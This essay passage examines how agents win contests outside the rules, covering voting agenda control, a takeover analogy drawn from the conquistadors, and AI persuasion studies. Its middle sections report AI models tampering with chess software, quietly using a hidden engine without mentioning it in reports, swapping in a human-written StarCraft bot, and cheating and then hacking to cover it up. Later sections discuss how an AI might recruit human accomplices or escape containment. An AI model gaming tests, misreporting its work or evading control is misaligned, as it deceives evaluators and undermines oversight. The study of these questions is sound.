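The best-developed theory of altering rules by authority concerns voting. A chair who decides which proposals come to a vote, and in what order, can often decide the result as well. Suppose three committee members rank three options like this:

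| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Z | X | Y |
| 3 | Y | Z | X |

Two out of three committee members prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so the options form a cycle like rock, paper and scissors. If the committee votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. A chair who wants X starts with Y against Z. Y wins that vote and then loses to X. The chair can get Y or Z instead by holding that option back until the second vote.

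This assumes that members vote for whichever option they prefer at each stage. If they look ahead, member 3 will see that helping Y in the first vote leads to X, her worst result, so she will vote for Z, which then beats X. A chair who expects this and wants X should put Y last, because member 2 will then support X in the first vote to stop Y from winning the second. The chair can still get any option, but needs a different order than if members did not look ahead.

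A procedural rule protects the committee better. Suppose X is the status quo and must enter the voting last, as Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally requires. The chair can then get X or Z, but never Y, because Y would lose to X in the final vote.

Majority-vote cycles are nearly unavoidable when proposals differ in more than one respect, such as the levels of two taxes. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved this for voters who each have an ideal point on a map of possible policies and prefer whatever lies closer to it. Unless some policy is unbeaten by every other, which almost never happens in two or more dimensions, a chain of majority votes connects any point on the map to any other, so a chair who sets the agenda can lead voters to any policy. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global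 Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended this to much more general preferences and noted that the chain can even end at a policy that everyone likes less than some alternative. With a single dimension, such as one tax rate, the median voter's favourite normally beats everything else and the chair loses this power.

A made-up example with money shows how such a chain works. A, B and C share 90 coins equally, each votes for whichever split gives them more, and only A can make proposals:

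| Proposal | A | B | C | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 30 | 30 | |
| First | 40 | 50 | 0 | A and B |
| Second | 0 | 89 | 1 | B and C |
| Third | 88 | 0 | 2 | A and C |

A then stops making proposals. The second proposal briefly leaves A with nothing, but it makes C so poor that two coins are enough to buy C's vote.

*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) sets out the favourable conditions the theorem needs. The chair must know what every voter wants and be free to put any number of options to the vote, in any order, however much the options differ. Voters must vote sincerely and act on even the slightest preference.

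Feld and colleagues also show that the chain may have to be very long. They call a line through the policy map a median line if no more than half of the voters' ideal points lie on either side of it, and they define the "yolk" as the smallest circle that touches every median line. Their geometry implies that a winning proposal can lie at most one yolk diameter further from the centre than the policy it replaces. If the yolk has a radius of 1, a chair needs at least ten votes to get from the centre to a policy 20 units away. If the radius is 0.1, the chair needs at least a hundred, which few committees would sit through. In *Stability induced by no quibbling*, Feld and Grofman find that outcomes also become stable if voters refuse to consider proposals too similar to the policy they would replace.

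Foresight gives voters only limited protection against a chair who controls the agenda. If the chair has to publish the whole agenda beforehand, far-sighted voters can rule out many extreme results. But *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) models a chair who makes one proposal at a time and adapts each to the previous result. That chair gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, from any starting point, even though the voters are far-sighted and she can't commit to later proposals. The result holds for many kinds of preferences, including those in disputes over how to divide something.

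The 90-coin example helps show why. Suppose exactly two votes remain and everybody looks ahead. In the last vote, A will offer one member one coin more than that member already has and leave the other with nothing. Suppose also that from an equal split A would pick B, and so finish with 59 coins to B's 31. C would then get nothing, so C will support a first proposal of 60 for A, 30 for B and 0 for C, because A will then need fewer coins to win C's vote than B's in the final round. A offers C a single coin and keeps 89.

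A model that only counted votes would treat these three members as equals. A has an advantage because A is the chair and has enough skill to know what the others want and plan ahead. A brilliant member who wasn't the chair could do this only by advising or deceiving the chair. The theorems also assume that the chair stays the same, so they leave out the possibility that B and C could vote A out or refuse to continue until they can make proposals too.

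### The argument from rich domains

A player without any authority can still look for moves that the rules failed to exclude. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that the real world is full of them, which would make it a rich domain, one that nobody can search completely. Pages on Arbital, a reference site he helped to create, set out the argument, which has roughly four steps:

1. Formal chess has a closed list of moves. In any position, one can write down everything a player may do next.
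2. A real game of chess takes place in a world that offers many more moves.
3. A smarter agent will find options that others can't foresee.
4. An agent's skill within the rules is therefore a poor guide to the most it could achieve.

Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists extra moves available to someone playing a game in the real world. A player could annoy the opponent, bribe them with candy, switch pieces when they aren't looking, pay off the referees, or sabotage the cameras to make the opponent look like the cheat. The player could also find another way to get whatever winning was supposed to bring. The page proposes assigning at least a one in three chance that any superintelligence with more options than a bare theorem-checker is "cognitively uncontainable", meaning that people could not think through in advance everything it might do.

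The claim about formal chess is true, but a closed list of legal moves doesn't make a player predictable. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that anyone who could always predict the moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play at least as well as Deep Blue. The ring attack on KataGo also used only legal moves. A closed list does limit the damage, since the worst that can happen on the board is a lost game. People can work out everything only in tiny games like tic-tac-toe, where a perfect player can do no better than draw against anyone who knows the basic strategy.

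The second step is plainly right about two people in a room, but less obviously right about a program that receives a position and sends back a move to a server that rejects illegal ones. Arbital answers that every computer is a physical object, and gives the hypothetical example of a machine that uses its own circuits as a radio to reach the internet. In a faintly similar real case, an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to produce a clock circuit produced a radio. This shows that surprising moves of this kind exist, but blind trial and error found this one, so finding one doesn't necessarily take much intelligence.

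Arbital's list also mixes different kinds of action. Choosing moves that are likely to fool a particular opponent is ordinary good play, and Leela does it in every odds game. Bribing a referee breaks existing tournament rules, and arbiters and police have long experience looking for it. Both players can also do most of the things on the list. If both can offer bribes, the result depends more on who has money and less on who plays well. Chess ratings then become less informative, but the better player's rating isn't necessarily too low.

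The third step is clearer if we separate being hard to predict from being effective. Arbital itself notes that an agent can surprise people by searching where they don't look, while being less competent than they are overall. The program that beat KataGo but lost to amateurs is an example.

Arbital describes a stronger kind of unpredictability, in which the agent knows relevant facts that others don't. Someone in the 11th century who wanted a cooler house might have thought of running river water over its surfaces. They would not have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they didn't know the physics that explains why it works. This is a good reason to distrust the thought "I can't see how anyone could do that." But even a genius in the 11th century could not have built an air conditioner, because that took centuries of experiments by many people, and then factories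 and power stations. The example compares two civilisations, which differ in knowledge and material resources as much as in how well anyone thinks. An agent that starts with today's knowledge would have to discover its new facts, and that could take time, equipment and experiments that other people might notice.

Some feats can be ruled out because the relevant science is well understood. For example, nobody expects an agent, however clever, to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. New ways of manipulating people are much harder to rule out, because human psychology is complicated and people have already found many surprising ways to manipulate each other.

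The largest gap in the argument is between being unable to rule out a winning move and concluding that the agent will find one. Calling a domain rich means that people can't prove there is no winning move outside the rules. For the agent to win that way, such a move has to exist, and the agent has to find it in time, be able to carry it out, and not be stopped. If each of these four conditions had a 70% chance of holding given the ones before it, the agent would have a 24% chance of winning this way. If each had a 95% chance, the agent's chance would be 81%. The argument doesn't establish which figures are closer to the truth.

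The argument that a stronger agent can choose the game gives engineers a good rule: anyone who builds a container for a dangerous system should assume it has a way out they haven't thought of, because wrongly assuming it has none is a far worse mistake than the reverse. A forecast needs a probability, which the argument doesn't supply. It establishes only that an agent's skill within the rules sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on its chance of getting its way, since either side can leave the game.

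### When breaking the rules pays

How much a player gains from breaking a rule depends on how that player was doing without it. Suppose a breach gives the player a 30% chance of winning, and that the player otherwise either forfeits the game or simply goes back to playing it:

| Position by rating | Chance by fair play | Breach, if failure forfeits the game | Breach, if failure costs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
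| 400 points behind | 9% | 30% | 36% |
| Level | 50% | 30% | 65% |
| 400 points ahead | 91% | 30% | 94% |

If a failed attempt to cheat means forfeiting, only the underdog benefits from trying. The underdog's cheating lowers the favourite's chance of winning from 91% to 70%, so the rating overstates the favourite's advantage. The favourite would benefit from cheating only if it worked more than 91% of the time. If failure carries no penalty, all three players gain by trying, though the underdog gains by far the most.

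These figures describe players who care only about winning. Most people also care about playing fairly, or about what others will think of them. Several experiments have tested whether AI agents are similarly reluctant to play unfairly by putting them in games they had almost no chance of winning.

### AI agents told to win

In early 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, set language models to play against a chess engine. The models entered their moves through a command line, which also gave them access to other parts of the computer. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 were quick to interfere with the game's software. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so when the researchers prompted them. A model with this kind of access could alter the stored board position, replace its opponent or get moves from another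 engine.

Those models are now old, but stronger ones still act outside the game. Dean Valentine ran similar chess experiments on GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model, and Hoang (2026) repeated them that November in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*. Astra was told that the test would measure its ability to play chess and to beat the best chess programs. Only a win scored. Astra could access a chess engine on the same computer, which the instructions didn't mention. It used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final reports.

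Hoang then changed the wording. When the phrase "your own ability" came with a definition that referred to the model's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning, Astra left the engine alone in all five games and lost them all. To find the smallest change that would work, Hoang tried 41 versions of the instructions three times each, and gave the five most promising ones ten new games:

| Change to the instructions | Games with engine use |
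|---|---|
| "Your own reasoning" in place of "your ability" | 1 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Your own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Your own ability means reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

The new games matter because, with 41 versions tested for only three games each, the best would look good partly by luck. None of the five versions forbade the engine. With ten games each, the differences among the five mean little, but the drop from 20 out of 20 is far too large to be chance.

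In the ten games with the simplest change, Astra lost nine and won one, presumably the game in which it used the engine. Scores of 97.5% and 10% against the same opponent are about 1,000 Elo points apart, so a slight change of wording shifted Astra's apparent strength by that much. A rating for such an agent has to specify whether it covers the model alone or the model with every tool it can access.

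*AI Made StarCraft Bot Swaps In Human Made Bot In Tournament* (Kotzer, 2026) describes a case from StarSkirmish, a fan-made contest in the video game StarCraft: Brood War. Each language model gets an hour to write a program, or bot, which then plays on one of three maps. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were the top two models. On 2 October, after its bot had struggled against human-written bots, Astra downloaded Stardust, a leading bot that a human programmer had created in 2020, and entered it in place of its own. The organiser, Kai McPheeters, restored Astra's earlier code and let it continue.

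Chess and StarCraft ratings are supposed to track a particular player, but if the swap had stood, Astra's results would have measured how well Stardust plays. The penalty was also close to the last column of the table above. Astra lost little more than the swap itself when it failed, which gives an agent that cares only about winning a reason to try again.

### Was it cheating?

International Business Times UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026) describes a debate over whether Astra had cheated, solved a problem or pursued its goal in an unexpected way. Kotzer is sure that Astra cheated but mentions no rule against entering somebody else's bot. A contest between bots written by models seems to imply such a rule, though, and the organiser evidently thought it did.

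Critics made a similar objection to Palisade's study. They argued that editing a chess file is often innocent. A programmer might do it to check how an engine behaves in a lost position, or a player to practise winning from a good one. It becomes cheating when the people involved understand the game as a test of chess skill. If someone were locked in a room with a chess engine, told that the only way out was to beat it, and escaped by editing the file, few people would call that cheating. A model that has free access to a computer and is told to win against an engine it can't beat might reasonably think it faces the same kind of puzzle.

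Defenders of the experiment replied that nearly all chess games follow well-known rules, which the models know. They also pointed out that most models in the standard version of the test didn't interfere with the game, which suggests that the instructions didn't obviously invite interference. The critics answered the first point by noting that the rules of chess are the same everywhere, so knowing them doesn't tell a model whether it is in a chess match or a puzzle that includes a chessboard. The second point is harder to dismiss. The models that played normally may have understood the situation less well, but the models that interfered may instead have cared less about what the tester wanted.

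One critic compared the models in the chess tests to landscapers whose client waves at a pile of branches in the garden and tells them to clear up the mess. The landscapers are at fault if they also demolish a nearby white gazebo, but the instruction is at fault if they throw away an unlabelled sculpture made of twigs. It is still unclear whether what the models did to the chess engine was their own fault, as with the gazebo, or the fault of the instruction, as with the sculpture.

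Hoang's results make the first version of the Astra test somewhat more like the sculpture example. OpenAI trained Astra to use tools, so "your ability" could reasonably include them, and Hoang distinguishes between failing to infer an unstated rule and knowingly breaking one. The results are strong evidence against the idea that Astra will use any available means to win, whatever the instructions say, because a definition of one or two words was enough to make it accept near-certain defeat.

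They are weaker evidence that Astra had misunderstood. An agent that knew what the tester wanted but exploited loose wording would also use the engine while the instructions were vague and stop once they were clear. Astra's failure to mention the engine fits this second explanation a little better, although nobody had asked about it. A better test would be to show the instructions to a model that isn't playing and ask whether their author would want it to use an engine. If it says no but then uses one when it plays, misunderstanding is no longer a good explanation.

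Brendan Long, replying to Hoang, argues that the distinction matters less for practical safety than it seems. Hoang could try 41 wordings and see which worked, but someone who gives an agent a real task needs to know in advance that it will do what they meant, and may not get another attempt. Long's example is an incident that Fortune (2026) also describes, in which OpenAI's models cheated on a test and then hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to cover it up. Long seems right about the danger, because an employee who does whatever nobody forbade is a liability even if each act is defensible. But the distinction still matters for choosing a remedy, since clearer instructions can fix an honest misunderstanding, while an agent that looks for gaps will find new ones as long as its instructions have any.

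Researchers can use the term "specification gaming" without making a moral judgment. They apply it to any system that satisfies the letter of its task but misses the point, such as a program that was supposed to win a boat race and instead drove in circles collecting bonus points. This neutral description is often enough to predict contests, because an opponent who is beaten by an outside move loses whether or not the winner knew better. But predicting whether an agent will break a clear rule requires knowing how it treats rules it understands, and most of these experiments tested vague rules.

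### An opponent who doesn't resist

Together, these cases are good evidence that some AI agents will leave a game when they are told to win, the way out is easy and the instructions are vague. This behavior has appeared in models from different companies, in two games, and in both a designed test and a public contest. This evidence supports the critics of titotal's experiment who expect a more general agent to look for a way out of a losing game.

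The cases provide much less evidence about whether leaving the game would work against an opponent who fights back. The chess engines could not notice interference, complain to an arbiter or interfere in return. Hoang's test was designed to see whether Astra would use an engine on the same computer, and it did. People had therefore foreseen Astra's outside move exactly, whereas Yudkowsky's argument is about moves they can't foresee. The StarCraft swap may have surprised the organiser, but it was easy to understand as soon as anyone saw it.

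The records may also be biased in the other direction, because people can report only the breaches they notice. An agent that left a game skilfully might appear as an ordinary winner. This worry is more than theoretical, since Astra didn't mention the engine in its final reports and Hoang learned about it from the game logs. Still, unnoticed successes can't count as evidence until somebody finds some.

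StarSkirmish is the only one of these contests in which somebody intervened, and the person with authority over the rules won easily. McPheeters controlled the server and could restore the old code, so he didn't need to be better than Astra at StarCraft or programming. To keep Stardust in the tournament, Astra would have had to hide the swap, persuade him to allow it or take control of the server from him, and Kotzer reports no attempt at any of these. A few hours after the rollback, McPheeters said that Astra could now beat top-tier bots with its own code, so apparently it had needed only more time to win, not Stardust.

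## Turning the opponent's resources against it

Fixed-contest models allow for soldiers' deaths but not for their defections, which make one army smaller and the other bigger. Chess works the same way, because a captured piece is out of the game. Real conflicts are often more like shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own.

### How defections change the odds

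Suppose 1,000 people face 100,000. In the ratio form, the smaller side's chance of winning depends heavily on where people go:

| What happens | Smaller side | Larger side | Smaller side's chance, r = 1 | Smaller side's chance, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Half the larger force goes home | 1,000 | 50,000 | 2% | 0.04% |
| 50,000 outsiders join the smaller side | 51,000 | 100,000 | 34% | 21% |
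| Half the larger force changes sides | 51,000 | 50,000 | 50.5% | 51% |

If one force outnumbers another by 100 to 1 and half of it goes home, the rest still outnumber the smaller force by 50 to 1. If that half changes sides instead, the force that was larger is slightly outnumbered.

If the larger side has k times the smaller side's force, it loses its lead once a fraction (1 − 1/k)/2 of its people defect to the smaller side. This fraction is 25% at 2 to 1, 45% at 10 to 1 and 49.5% at 100 to 1, and it never exceeds half. If the smaller side could only kill its enemies or drive them away, it would have to remove 50%, 90% and 99% of them at the same ratios. The starting ratio is therefore a poor guide to the result when people can defect in large numbers.

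The calculation assumes that defectors fight as well for their new side as they did for their old one. If each is worth only half as much, a side outnumbered 100 to 1 needs 66% of the enemy to defect. If each is worth a tenth as much, it needs 90%.

It also counts a victory for the 51,000 as a victory for the original 1,000, who are only 2% of the new army. If the winners divide the prize equally, the original 1,000 have a 50.5% chance of getting one fifty-first of it, an expected share of about 1%. With r = 1, that is exactly what they could expect before anyone defected. They gain only if they can take more than an equal share, perhaps because they lead the new army, bargain well or cheat the others.

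A side can gain strength in several ways, and some are easier to reverse than others. It can capture guns, money or a port, but it usually has to win a smaller fight first. It can persuade the enemy's people to defect, though they may change their minds again. It can recruit allies from outside the dispute, who add to its strength without reducing the enemy's and keep their own leaders and aims. Or it can hijack something that still appears to belong to the enemy, such as a computer account. The enemy may keep trusting it, but can often take it back once they notice.

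### Three small expeditions

In a blog post for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo (2020) uses three conquests of the early 1500s to argue that a small force can take over a large region with only modest advantages. He was responding to people who thought an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses, by Kokotajlo's count. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, a textbook account, gives 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon. The Aztec Empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlan. On the way there, Cortés found allies among people who resented Aztec rule. The emperor let him into the capital, where Cortés took him hostage and ruled through him. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own landed to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and added the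 survivors to his army. In 1520 the city rose against the Spaniards and drove them out with heavy losses. The Spaniards took refuge in Tlaxcala, which joined them in a general uprising against the Aztecs.

For the final assault in 1521, Kokotajlo gives about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. The Spaniards were therefore about 1% of their own side. Alone, they would have been outnumbered by at least 80 to 1. With their allies, the ratio was between 3.7 to 1 against them and 2.5 to 1 in their favour. In the ratio form with a skill term, λ, and r = 1, the Spaniards would have needed a λ of 80 to 300 for an even chance without allies, and at most 3.7 with them. Someone who counted only Spaniards would have given Cortés almost no chance and, after he won, might have greatly overestimated his men's skill.

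Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, when the empire had recently suffered an epidemic and was in the middle of a civil war. He arranged a peaceful meeting with the emperor, ambushed his retinue and took him hostage. The Spaniards gave orders through the emperor for months, murdered him, and then took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of some Inca generals. Manco Inca, one of the puppet rulers they installed, escaped and led a revolt. He wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco. Spain did not fully control the region until 1572.

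The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque set out to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo dates the plan to 1506 and its completion to 1513. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and he too relied on local allies. In several battles his enemies had more cannon than he did, although Portuguese ships, armour and guns were somewhat better.

Kokotajlo thinks that better weapons explain only part of the Europeans' success. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and left. He thinks the Europeans' other advantage was strategic and diplomatic cunning, which came largely from experience. Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done, and the Portuguese had long practice at capturing ports around Africa. Their opponents had never dealt with such people and often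 misjudged what they would dare to do. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI would not need godlike technology to take over, and that a similar advantage in cunning might be enough.

### Disease, civil war and missing failures

Critics replied that disease was the main reason the Spanish won. Smallpox had killed the previous Inca emperor and his heir, which set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* credits smallpox as much as military resources and strategy for the fall of Tenochtitlan. Critics also pointed out that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, and that Africans, unlike Native Americans, had some immunity to European diseases.

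Kokotajlo added a caveat to his post limiting its conclusions to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three long history books. He argues that disease played no part in Afonso's success, that smallpox killed many of Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and that it arrived after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and won over Tlaxcala. He adds that even if disease had reduced each empire's strength by 90%, the survivors would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards.

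The 90% argument assumes that a society that loses nine tenths of its people loses nine tenths of its strength. The critics think it loses much more, because the survivors are often sick, hungry and without leaders. The timing of the epidemic is better evidence for Kokotajlo, but only for the first half of the conquest. Cortés gained a hostage and allies before the epidemic, but then lost the city and retook it only after smallpox had struck. When Kokotajlo studied the conquest in more detail, he put Cortés's chance of winning without disease at definitely above 10% and possibly above 50%, though a chance close to 10% would mean Cortés was very lucky.

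Disease also changed the balance between the Spaniards and their allies. An epidemic that killed half of both native armies would leave the ratio between those armies the same but double the Spaniards' share of their own side. Later epidemics increased that share further. This probably helped Spain take more than an equal share of the prize when it broke its treaties and imposed its rule on its former allies.

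Many historians object to the idea that a few Spaniards recruited an army. Tlaxcala was an independent state and an old enemy of the Aztecs, and its leaders were using the Spaniards for their own ends. The Aztec Empire was less than a century old and widely hated, so other cities had their own reasons to rebel. Some joined Cortés and later abandoned him, while others stayed neutral or loyal to Tenochtitlan. On this view, Cortés's cunning explains less of the result, because much of his allied force was already looking for a chance to fight the Aztecs. Kokotajlo can answer that an outsider can usually find some division to exploit, since civil wars and discontented subjects are common. That is true, but the opponent's unity then matters at least as much as the attacker's skill.

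Some of these historians also say the Spaniards conquered much less than the usual story suggests, because most people in the region lived outside effective Spanish control for a long time. Kokotajlo replies that the decisive moment comes earlier, when the losing side can no longer drive the invaders out.

Kokotajlo answers the charge that he chose only successes by arguing that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and that there was no second Indian Ocean where the Portuguese could have failed. He also says he had not heard of Afonso until he went looking for a third case, which he expected to find. This is a reasonable answer about large empires, but small expeditions did fail elsewhere. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had come to arrest Cortés, later led about 300 men inland in Florida, and only four survived. The Spaniards also had much more trouble with the Maya,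 who were already divided among many small states, so seizing one ruler did not give the Spaniards an empire's officials and armies. The three successes are also not independent evidence, since Pizarro had Cortés's example to copy.

None of the three cases fully supports the argument on its own. Cortés and Pizarro took over whole empires, but epidemics helped them. Afonso had no such help, but he took only ports, and he had better ships. Together, the cases are strong evidence that a small force can end up ruling a much larger one when it finds enough allies, but weaker evidence that modest advantages in technology and cunning will usually be enough to find those allies.

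### Can AI win people over?

Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover might be a conflict between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers that gradually become its real rulers. For that to happen, AI systems would have to be good at persuading people.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in almost 19,000 conversations. In three of their four experiments, participants rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and then rated it again. The researchers measured each effect against a chat about a neutral topic:

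| Human persuaders | How far they moved people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could earn large bonuses. Most then came back for eight hours of coaching, with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching reduced the AI's lead by about a third.

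The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Normally it replied almost at once with about 300 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. Slowing it down also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. On this evidence, the AI and the coached debaters were about equally persuasive per word, so the AI's advantage came more from how much it wrote than from skill. Text chat may also be the format that suits it best.

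Among people who opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. The 48% is close to the share of defectors that the 1,000 needed, but changing one's mind about a policy is a much smaller step than changing sides in a conflict. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect.

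The fourth experiment measured an actual, though tiny, transfer of resources. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. People who will give a few pence to a well-known charity may be much less willing to help an AI against its developers.

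The participants in these experiments had agreed to talk with someone who might try to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to wait for an opening and hide its attempts to persuade. They built the chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After a month, they instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other users had the ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

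The covert campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation's effect would amount to 21 percentage points and the covert campaign's to 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

One reason for the difference is that covert persuasion often failed to reach users. Four in ten users in the covert group never saw a mention of basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. This explains only part of the difference, because Velez and colleagues estimate that users who did receive the arguments moved by 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212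 in the open one.

Users in the covert group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they used it about as much as other users during the study. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people, but it would also be easier to catch.

The tenfold difference probably exaggerates the weakness of covert persuasion. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that such effects shrink a lot within months. The researchers also told the covert chatbot to be restrained and had not trained it specially to persuade. Still, the two studies together suggest that AI can be very persuasive when people agree to discuss a subject with it, but much less so when it must conceal its purpose.

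An AI that wanted accomplices might need only a few people in the right jobs, rather than a shift in average opinion. But anyone it asked could report it. Suppose one person in 1,000 would help if asked and one in 100 would report the request. An AI that asked people at random would have a 9% chance of finding a helper before someone reported it. If it could pick out people of whom one in ten would help, with the same risk of a report, its chance would rise to 91%. The persuasion experiments don't test how well an AI can choose whom to ask.

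### When both sides recruit

The larger side can recruit too. Suppose each side recruits 5% of the other's members every month. Starting from 1,000 against 100,000, the smaller side gains 5,000 people in the first month and loses 50. The sides get closer in size until each has 50,500. If the smaller side instead recruits 10% a month while the larger still recruits 5%, the smaller side ends up with two thirds of all members. Each side's long-run share depends only on the two rates.

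This example favors the smaller side because it assumes that 1,000 recruiters can reach 100,000 people. If every recruit takes up an existing member's time, two equally persuasive sides stay the same size. A more persuasive side still grows, but slowly at first. It takes almost four years to reach half the total if each of the original 1,000 makes a net gain of one person every ten months and recruiting gets harder as fewer opponents remain. An AI system that can hold millions of conversations at once avoids much of this limit, as long as people keep talking to it and its opponents don't have equally good systems.

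The conquistadors were also divided. Cortés had to fight the men who came to arrest him, and Pizarro's followers later fought a civil war. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler exploited these quarrels to win. He thinks cunning is part of the answer but that other causes mattered more, and that the Spaniards were presumably united in the ways that mattered. A model of AI recruitment therefore needs an assumption about how easily AI systems would change sides, as well as how easily people would. If developers could persuade some AI systems to report on others, the developers would also gain resources from their opponent.

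### The Binance theft

In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by hijacking one of its own AI tools. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that the FBI and the US Secret Service blame a North Korean hacking group. North Korea denies it.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's account. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for the wallets that hold Binance's cryptocurrency downloaded a developer tool containing malicious code. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what his job was and who his colleagues were. In September, they contacted another engineer, who was looking for a new job, and pretended to represent a fictitious company. After several interviews,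 including a video call with a supposed chief executive, they gave him a coding test that infected his computer.

On 20 October the attackers used that computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that approves payments from the wallets. Within four minutes they had taken 233 million units of the currency XRP, before moving on to bitcoin and other currencies.

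In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that the only new element in the attack was the victim's AI. The fake recruiter, the malicious files and the reused credentials were all familiar methods, and he says that "none of it required a model". It is unclear how much harder the theft would have been without the AI tool. People planned the attack, so it is not evidence that an AI could have carried it out alone. But it shows that comparing the two sides' resources can be misleading, because Binance owned the computers, the AI tool and the payment service throughout, yet the thieves were able to use the payment service for a few crucial minutes.

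The thieves then had trouble using some of the money. *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Tether and Circle, which issue digital currencies tied to the dollar and can freeze them, blocked more than $2.3 billion within an hour of the alarm. By 3 November, companies had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. The FBI published the addresses holding stolen funds and asked other companies to refuse transactions with them, while the thieves made thousands of exchanges to hide where the money came from. About $3.4 billion was still missing, presumably far more than the attack had cost, so the theft was probably well worth it even though the thieves lost almost half of what they took.

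Hijacked access stays useful for much less time than information about who does which job, because an owner can replace a computer or a password in a day. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance rebuilt its systems and cancelled the affected engineers' credentials. But the company's quick response in June had not helped against what the attackers already knew.

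How soon an owner notices depends partly on its employees. Segal points out that an employee who suspects a job interview was fake has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting they looked for another job on a company laptop. He has no evidence that this happened at Binance. He suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish employees who report such a mistake.

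## Chance, skill ceilings and contests that cannot be avoided

Choosing arenas, hiding, changing rules and recruiting opponents all reward an agent that is good at finding opportunities. Some critics think such an agent would still win less often than its lead in skill suggests, because extra skill soon stops helping in some tasks, luck decides most of the results in others, and an agent can't always avoid contests that suit it badly. Each of these premises could be true even if the others were false.

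### Where extra skill stops helping

A player who knows the basic strategy at tic-tac-toe can always draw, so even a superintelligence could not beat them. A game's skill ceiling is the level of play beyond which more skill no longer improves results, and tic-tac-toe has a low one. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) contrasts tic-tac-toe with chess, where people play well below the ceiling, and with pinball, where the ceiling is low because nobody can plan more than a few bounces ahead.

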